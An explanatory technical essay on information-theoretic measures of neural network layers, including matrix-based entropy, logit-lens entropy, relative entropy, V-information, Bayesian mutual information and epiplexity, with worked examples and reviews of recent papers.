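The measure doesn't have to depend on the vectors' lengths. *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019) uses an older definition, which divides each similarity by the square root of the product of the two vectors' similarities with themselves. When the similarities are dot products, this cancels the lengths, so the entropy of the 101 perpendicular vectors would stay at 6.66 bits however long the first one became.

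Later studies report the same dip but interpret it differently. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) used two related measures of how many directions the vectors occupy, and found a low point in the middle layers and a rise in the final layers of all eight models it tested. The Qwen models also had an early peak, but the Llama and Mistral models did not. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports near-zero entropy in the middle of a standard model and says the token representations have collapsed into a few dimensions. But a single very long vector would also produce near-zero entropy, even if the other tokens' vectors had not collapsed.

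### Matrix-based entropy and performance

Skean and colleagues also tested how useful each layer's vectors are for 32 text tasks, such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16% across models, and the best layer was often near the middle.

In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy and the paper's other measures correlated strongly with task scores across layers. Layers with lower prompt entropy tended to score higher. This is weak evidence that low entropy makes a layer useful, because the model has only 24 layers and many other properties change with depth.

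Other results differ on where the best layers are. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the tests on larger models and again found the best scores between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* found weak performance around the low point of entropy and the best scores in the last few layers. In a model whose entropy stayed roughly constant with depth, performance still dropped in the middle layers, so the drop does not depend on a dip in entropy.

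Goel and colleagues looked for high entropy in the second half of the network because they wanted a layer whose states would help a smaller model guess the next tokens. They take the variation in entropy as a sign that some layers are more informative than others. The two vectors at cosine 0.9 show that this does not follow if "informative" means containing information about the prompt.

One of Skean and colleagues' theorems presents dataset entropy as an upper limit on $I(X;T)$, but the proof uses ordinary discrete entropy, which they call "analogous" to dataset entropy. The limit fails for the matrix-based entropy that the paper measures. In the same example, two equally likely prompts whose vectors have cosine 0.9 give $I(X;T) = 1$ bit but a matrix-based entropy of only 0.29 bits.

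### The entropy of the predicted next token

A language model turns its final state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same last step to an earlier layer. *TriLens* (2026), which uses the method to detect false statements by models, writes it as

$$q = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(z)\big), \qquad H(q) = \sum_v q_v \log \frac{1}{q_v}.$$

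Here $z$ is the state at one token position, Norm is the model's final normalization, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities $q_v$. The average is over possible next tokens for one prompt. If four tokens each have probability 1/4, $H(q)$ is 2 bits, even though the prompt determines $z$ and therefore all four probabilities.

Invertible layers can raise or lower the entropy of the token probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and the state's two coordinates are their scores. The state (3, 0) gives probabilities of about 95% and 5%, or 0.28 bits. A layer that rotates the state by 45 degrees makes the scores equal and raises the entropy to 1 bit. Rotating by another 45 degrees gives (0, 3) and lowers the entropy back to 0.28 bits.

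The data processing inequality implies that a token drawn from $q$ carries no more information about the prompt than the state does. But the next layer receives the state, not $q$, so the inequality doesn't determine whether $H(q)$ rises or falls from one layer to the next.

Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, tracked this entropy through 12 models from the GPT, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They found that its profile across relative depth depends more on a model's family than on its size. In GPT models, the entropy started high and gradually fell as the predictions narrowed. In Llama models, it started low, rose to a long plateau and fell near the end.

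*The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports a GPT-like pattern in a fine-tuned GPT-2. At the positions where the model writes out its reasoning, entropy was high in the early layers and had fallen by layers 8 to 9 of 12.

Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy as more tokens becoming candidates for the prediction, and a fall as some dropping out. To check this, they counted how many of the most probable tokens it takes to reach 60% of the total probability. In four models, changes in this count had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in entropy, so entropy is a reasonable guide to the number of candidates.

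A low-entropy prediction can still be wrong. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used the logit lens to predict Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty about the correct one. Perplexity was above 10,000 in early layers and between 10 and 25 at the last. An early Llama layer with low entropy may therefore be giving high probability to the wrong tokens, perhaps because its states are not yet in the format the final step requires.

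To test whether the rises matter, Ali and colleagues skipped selected layers while six models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the four Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises did more harm than skipping layers with large falls, but the fourth showed the opposite. They used skipping random layers as the comparison, which does not control for depth. The largest rise in Llama probably comes early, and removing an early layer may damage a model for reasons unrelated to the number of candidates.

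### Relative entropy between layers

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same values:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \int p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx.$$

Relative entropy is the average number of extra bits it takes to record values drawn from a distribution $p$ with a code designed for a distribution $q$. It is zero only if the distributions are the same.

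Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson (*Towards quantifying information flows*, 2021) used relative entropy to compare a network's input layer, $p$, with each later layer, $q$. They were exploring an analogy with the renormalization group, a method in physics for describing a system after repeatedly removing its fine detail. In the Ising model, a set of magnetic spins that each point up or down, they removed half of the spins at each step. The relative entropy between the original system and the reduced one rose and then levelled off.

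The curve had the same shape in tanh networks with random initial weights, both before and after training on images. The MNIST networks had 30 layers, nearly all with 784 units, and the calculation treated each layer's activations as Gaussian. In the curve fitted to one trained network, the value rose to 98% of its plateau within ten layers.

Relative entropy depends only on the two distributions, not on which input leads to which activation. If a layer maps a standard Gaussian input $x$ to $-x$, the distribution is unchanged, so $D = 0$, and the layer keeps all the information about $x$. If a noisy layer instead replaced $x$ with an independent draw from the same Gaussian, $D$ would also be zero, but the layer would keep no information about $x$.

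The paper's formula also departs from the definition above. It averages $\log p(x) - \log q(f(x))$, so it evaluates the later layer's density at that layer's own activation $f(x)$ instead of at $x$. If $q$ describes the later layer correctly, the result is $h(f(X)) - h(X)$, the change in differential entropy. The two quantities differ even for a single unit with a standard Gaussian input:

| Layer | Relative entropy | Result of the paper's formula |
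|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | 0.46 bits | 1 bit |
| $x/2$ | 1.16 bits | −1 bit |
| $-x$ | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Erdmenger and colleagues noticed that their relative entropy values could fall, and even become negative, when layers got narrower, although true relative entropy is never negative. They traced this to a missing Jacobian factor and avoided the problem by keeping the width constant up to the last two layers, which they left off the graph. They also describe the change in their measure as ultimately "a Gaussian changing its width".

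Relative entropy has its own data processing inequality. If two input distributions, such as photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, pass through the same layer, the relative entropy between them cannot increase. The inequality does not apply to comparisons between a network's input and its later layers.

Erdmenger and colleagues suggest that the total information content stops changing once the curve plateaus, although they caution that the measure is coarse. In exact arithmetic, information about the input does not change before the plateau either, because tanh layers of constant width are invertible for almost all weights.

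Their experiments also show that the curve depends little on whether inputs stay distinguishable. In very wide random networks of this kind, the activations for different inputs become more alike with depth if the variance of the weights is below a critical value, while the activations for similar inputs drift apart if it is above that value. They tested networks on both sides of the critical value, and the curve had the same shape in all of them.

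## If no information is added, why are later layers more useful?

Mutual information measures what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses encrypted messages to show why this matters. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts messages encrypted with RSA, a standard method, and knows the public key used to encrypt them. In principle, the eavesdropper could work out the original text, so the encrypted messages have as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the originals do. In practice, the calculation takes far too long if the key is long enough. Decrypting the messages adds no Shannon information, but it makes the plans readable.

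A later layer can be more useful than an earlier one because a model that takes it as input may need less computation, or fewer training examples, to extract the information about the label. The amount of that information, $I(Y;T)$, is no higher in the later layer.

### A linear reader and the XOR of two bits

Let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair bits, and let the label $Y$ be their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits determine the label, so together they carry 1 bit of information about it.

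Now suppose that the reader, the model that tries to predict the label, is a logistic regression. It computes a score $s = w_1a + w_2b + c$ and gives the label 1 a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For any choice of weights,

$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

The inputs on the left have label 1 and those on the right have label 0, so the reader cannot raise one group's total score without raising the other's by the same amount. Its best option is to output 1/2 for every input. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, the same as without the input.

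A hidden layer with two ReLU units, $h_1 = \max(0, a+b)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, a+b-1)$, solves the problem.

| $a, b$ | $h_1, h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sum $h_1 - 2h_2$ equals the label. With large enough weights, a logistic regression on the hidden layer can bring the remaining uncertainty about the label as close to zero as we like, so it extracts 1 bit of information about the label. Yet the hidden layer has less entropy than the input, 1.5 bits instead of 2, because it merges (0, 1) with (1, 0).

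### Predictive V-information

Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set of models, $\mathcal{V}$, from which the reader may choose. Each model $f$ turns a state $t$ into a probability $f[t](y)$ for each label $y$. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that models in the set can reach or approach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\big].$$

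$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for a reader that has no state to look at. The predictive V-information is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T).$$

For the logistic regression above, the V-information is $1 - 1 = 0$ bits from the input and $1 - 0 = 1$ bit from the hidden layer. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. The definition requires that the reader can always ignore the state, so V-information is never negative.

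V-information, unlike mutual information, depends on direction, which the arrow in the notation shows. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no known fast method on ordinary computers recovers them from their product. A reader limited to fast methods can therefore learn the product from the primes, but little about the primes from the product.

Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating the data processing inequality. The theorem still holds, because it concerns mutual information, which is a different quantity. A version of it also holds for V-information if the reader can apply the layer itself. Suppose a layer computes $Z = g(T)$, and for every model $f$ in $\mathcal{V}$, applying $g$ and then $f$ is also a model in $\mathcal{V}$. Anything the reader can do with $Z$ it can then do with $T$, so $I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y)$ cannot exceed $I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y)$. Usable information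 rises only when a layer does something the reader could not. For example, a layer without an activation function never helps a linear reader unless the size of the reader's weights is limited.

If the reader has the true label frequencies, V-information can rise no higher than $I(Y;T)$, which is at most the input's information about the label. In the XOR example, this limit is 1 bit, and the hidden layer reaches it.

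V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for sufficiently simple sets of models, the estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ with $N$ samples, so quadrupling the samples halves it. Very flexible models can overfit the sample, which makes the estimate unreliable.

### Choosing the reader

The result depends on the reader. If the logistic regression can also use the product $ab$, it can compute $a + b - 2ab$, which equals the XOR. It can then recover the full bit from the input, so the hidden layer adds no usable information for this reader. A claim that usable information rises with depth therefore means little unless it specifies the reader.

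Researchers most often choose a linear probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) found that linear probes separated the classes increasingly well at deeper layers. The paper attributes this to the last layer, which is linear and so forces the earlier layers to make the classes linearly separable.

This is a good reason to use a linear reader on a classifier's last hidden layer, but a weaker one in the middle of a network, where the next layers are not limited to weighted sums. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, object that restricting probes to linear ones "seems arbitrary".

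Probe accuracy rises with depth because researchers attach the same small probe at every layer, so it measures how much of the processing the network has already done. Using the rest of the network in place of the probe would not show a rise. If we keep its weights fixed, it makes the same prediction from every layer, so the curve is flat. If we retrain it at each depth, an earlier layer has more layers after it, and these can always reproduce what the layers after a later one compute. With perfect training, usable information can then only stay level or fall with depth.

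Usable information can also fall with depth. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measured V-information in Llama models and generally found more of it in intermediate layers than in the last one. It rose steadily through some layers and then levelled off or declined.

How much a deeper layer seems to add also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a label consists of two independent fair bits, and a probe can read only the first bit from the word embeddings and only the second from a deeper layer. Each probe gets 1 bit, so the deeper layer seems to add nothing. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method by Hewitt and colleagues that avoids this mistake by training one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings and the deeper layer together. In the example, the second probe gets 2 bits, so the layer adds 1.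 With this method, deeper layers of the language models ELMo and RoBERTa added more than separate comparisons had suggested.

### Probing with the best possible reader

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued against restricting the reader at all. For any probe,

$$I(Y;T) \ge H(Y) - \text{the probe's average surprise},$$

so a better probe gives a closer estimate of the mutual information. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

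The same paper points out that we would learn little about the network from the exact value. The recovery of prompts from hidden states is evidence that every sentence produces different states. If so, the states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. A perfect probe would therefore measure only a property of the language, such as how far context determines a word's part of speech.

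Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect ones. They trained probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages from the states of BERT and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the labels had 3.61 bits of entropy. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. In Basque, the BERT probe left more uncertainty than the fastText probe, 0.36 bits compared with 0.29, and the BERT probe did better in only five of the languages. Yet a BERT state that is unique to its sentence also determines the word, so it must hold at least as much information as the word's fixed vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the difficulty of training probes on limited data.

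BERT did better at labelling the grammatical relation between two words, a task that depends more on context. It beat fastText in all 11 languages, but by at most 12% of the label's entropy. The paper concludes that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easily a probe can extract information, but leaves that definition to future work.

### Readers with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell proposed such a definition a year later. They limit how many examples the reader can learn from, rather than which functions it can compute. Their reader is a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs, updates them on $N$ labelled examples and predicts new labels. "Bayesian mutual information" is the amount by which access to the state lowers the agent's average surprise.

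This quantity can be negative because the average uses the true probabilities, not the agent's own. For example, an agent might wrongly believe that two independent fair bits tend to match. Before seeing the first bit, it gives each value of the second a probability of 1/2, so its average surprise at the second bit is 1 bit. After seeing the first bit, it gives a match a probability of 2/3, and its average surprise rises to about 1.085 bits. The first bit has therefore provided about −0.085 bits of information.

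Processing can increase Bayesian mutual information even when it is invertible. In the paper's example, the input is a count drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean, and the label is more likely to be 1 the further the count is above that mean. An agent who sees a count of 12 does not know whether that is high or low. If a function subtracts the true mean, say 8, the agent sees +4 and can predict the label as well as anyone could. Subtracting 8 is reversible, so the ordinary mutual information stays the same.

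lydianottingham objects that the agent did not know the true mean, so the function has brought in new information. This is right if we treat the mean as unknown. As with random weights, the inequality holds once the mean is given.

The objection is weaker for encryption. lydianottingham argues that someone who tries every possible decryption could not recognize the right one without outside knowledge of the language. But in the basic form of RSA, an eavesdropper can test any guess by encrypting it with the public key and comparing the result with the intercepted message. Decryption then supplies only the result of a long calculation. The XOR example does not depend on outside knowledge either. A wide enough layer of ReLU units with random weights would almost certainly make the XOR readable by a linear probe, even though those weights were chosen without labelled examples.

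With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and V-information if they do not. Pimentel and Cotterell therefore studied how quickly Bayesian mutual information rises with the number of examples. They trained probes on anywhere from one example to the whole dataset in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using states from BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, fastText vectors, and random vectors.

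For parts of speech, random vectors needed the most data but slowly approached fastText. In English, ALBERT made the information easiest to extract. For grammatical relations, the three BERT-type models had negative values when there were few examples, because the probes overfitted the models' long state vectors. FastText's values stayed positive. Which layer is more useful can therefore depend on how many examples the reader has.

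### When preprocessing helps a classifier

Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, study the same effect through classification errors. Engineers often clean up or encode images before classifying them, although the inequality implies that this cannot add information about the class. Turgeman and Tirer first prove that preprocessing never helps an ideal classifier, one that knows the true probabilities. They then examine a classifier that has to learn from $N$ examples per class.

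The theory uses two equally common classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a Gaussian centred on $\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The classifier averages the training examples of each class and assigns a new example to the nearer average. With unlimited data, it becomes the ideal classifier. Its error rate is approximately

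$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \left(\frac{d}{2S} + 1\right)\frac{1}{N} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{N^2}}}\right), \qquad S = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2},$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. $S$ measures how well separated the classes are.

The preprocessing step projects each example onto $k$ dimensions, where $k < d$, while preserving the length of $\mu$. This replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula and leaves $S$ unchanged, so the error falls for every finite $N$. The discarded directions contain nothing that distinguishes the classes, but random variation in the training examples makes the two averages differ along them, which misleads the classifier. The table gives the formula's values for one of the paper's settings, with $d = 2{,}000$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $S = 2.25$.

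| Training examples per class | Error without preprocessing | Error with preprocessing | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | 46.7% | 2% |
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% | 22% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0% |

The classifier is close to guessing either way when it has almost no data, and it learns by itself to ignore the irrelevant directions when it has unlimited data, so the benefit is largest in between. The paper proves that this maximum benefit increases as the classes become better separated.

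The projection has to encode some information about the direction of $\mu$. Turgeman and Tirer show that an algorithm can learn this from unlabelled examples. This partly supports lydianottingham's point that the data used to create a processing function matter, because the classifier benefits from examples that it could not have used directly.

Experiments with neural networks showed the same pattern. In one, Turgeman and Tirer added noise to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and trained a classifier on them with or without a denoising network in front. As the training set grew, the percentage by which denoising reduced the error rose and then fell, with a higher peak when there was less noise. A denoiser trained without clean images gave similar results, so the gain does not seem to depend on outside information from the 15,000 clean images used to train the first denoiser,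 which the classifier never had.

In another experiment, an encoder turned each noisy photograph from Mini-ImageNet into a list of 256 numbers. The encoder was trained on all the noisy images without their labels. A small network trained on these lists made fewer errors than a large one trained on the images, and the benefit again rose and then fell as the number of labelled examples increased. The classifiers differed as well as their inputs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the encoding.

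### Entropy for an observer with limited time

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines two quantities that, unlike V-information and Bayesian mutual information, do not require a label. They measure how much of the data looks random to an observer with limited computing time and how much is structure that the observer can learn.

Suppose we want to describe some data $X$ in as few bits as possible. We can first write down a program $P$ that assigns a probability to every possible value of $X$, and then encode the actual value using those probabilities. Only programs that run within a time limit $\tau$ count. Let $P^*$ be the program that minimizes the total expected length,

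$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits. The two parts of the minimum are the epiplexity, $S_\tau(X)$, and the time-bounded entropy, $H_\tau(X)$:

$$S_\tau(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_\tau(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right].$$

A string of a million fair coin tosses has a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every string. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has very little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if its patterns take a long program to describe and using that program shortens the encoding of the data by more than the program's own length.

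Time-bounded entropy can rise under a deterministic function. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed of $k$ bits into a longer string of $n$ bits that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses, except with a negligible advantage $\varepsilon$. Finzi and colleagues prove that if such a generator $G$ exists, then for observers limited to polynomial time (the usual definition of "fast" in cryptography),

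$$H_\tau(G(\text{seed})) - H_\tau(\text{seed}) > n - k - n\varepsilon - c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. If a fast program could encode the output in noticeably fewer than $n$ bits, it could also tell the output from coin tosses, which the definition of the generator rules out.

A deterministic function cannot increase Shannon entropy. When a pseudorandom generator expands a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits.

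In this sense, entropy can increase through a deterministic function, but the increase makes the output harder to predict without making it more useful. The generator's output has almost no epiplexity, so a fast observer can learn almost nothing from it.

Finzi and colleagues also tested functions that create structure, using elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. For each rule, they ran random rows of 64 cells for 48 steps and trained language models on 100 million tokens of data to predict the last row from the first.

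| Rule | Training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

Under all three rules, the first row determines the last, so the Shannon entropy of the last row given the first is zero. The rules differ in how hard it is to calculate the last row. Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the pattern has only moved 48 places to the right (if the ends of the row are joined). The models found no shortcut for Rule 30. They partly learned the patterns that Rule 54 produces, and learned more of them with more computation.

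The values in this experiment are estimates, since nobody can search through all possible programs. One of the paper's methods estimates a trained network's description length from the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A large, prolonged fall in loss indicates that the network has learned a lot of structure. A second method is more rigorous but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The two methods gave different absolute values but usually ranked datasets in a similar order.

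All of this work concerns data for training models. To extend it to the layers of a network, a researcher could treat each layer's states as data and compare how well a time-limited program predicts a label from each. This would take a lot of compute, because every layer would require many training runs. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes a related obstacle, that existing estimation methods do not naturally provide a signal that takes little enough compute to train representations on directly.

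Such a comparison would have the advantage over V-information of counting the length of the program. A reader of an early layer could run the next layer if it had enough time, but its program would have to include that layer's weights. A reader of the next layer would not need those weights, so its program could be shorter by up to the number of bits needed to describe them.
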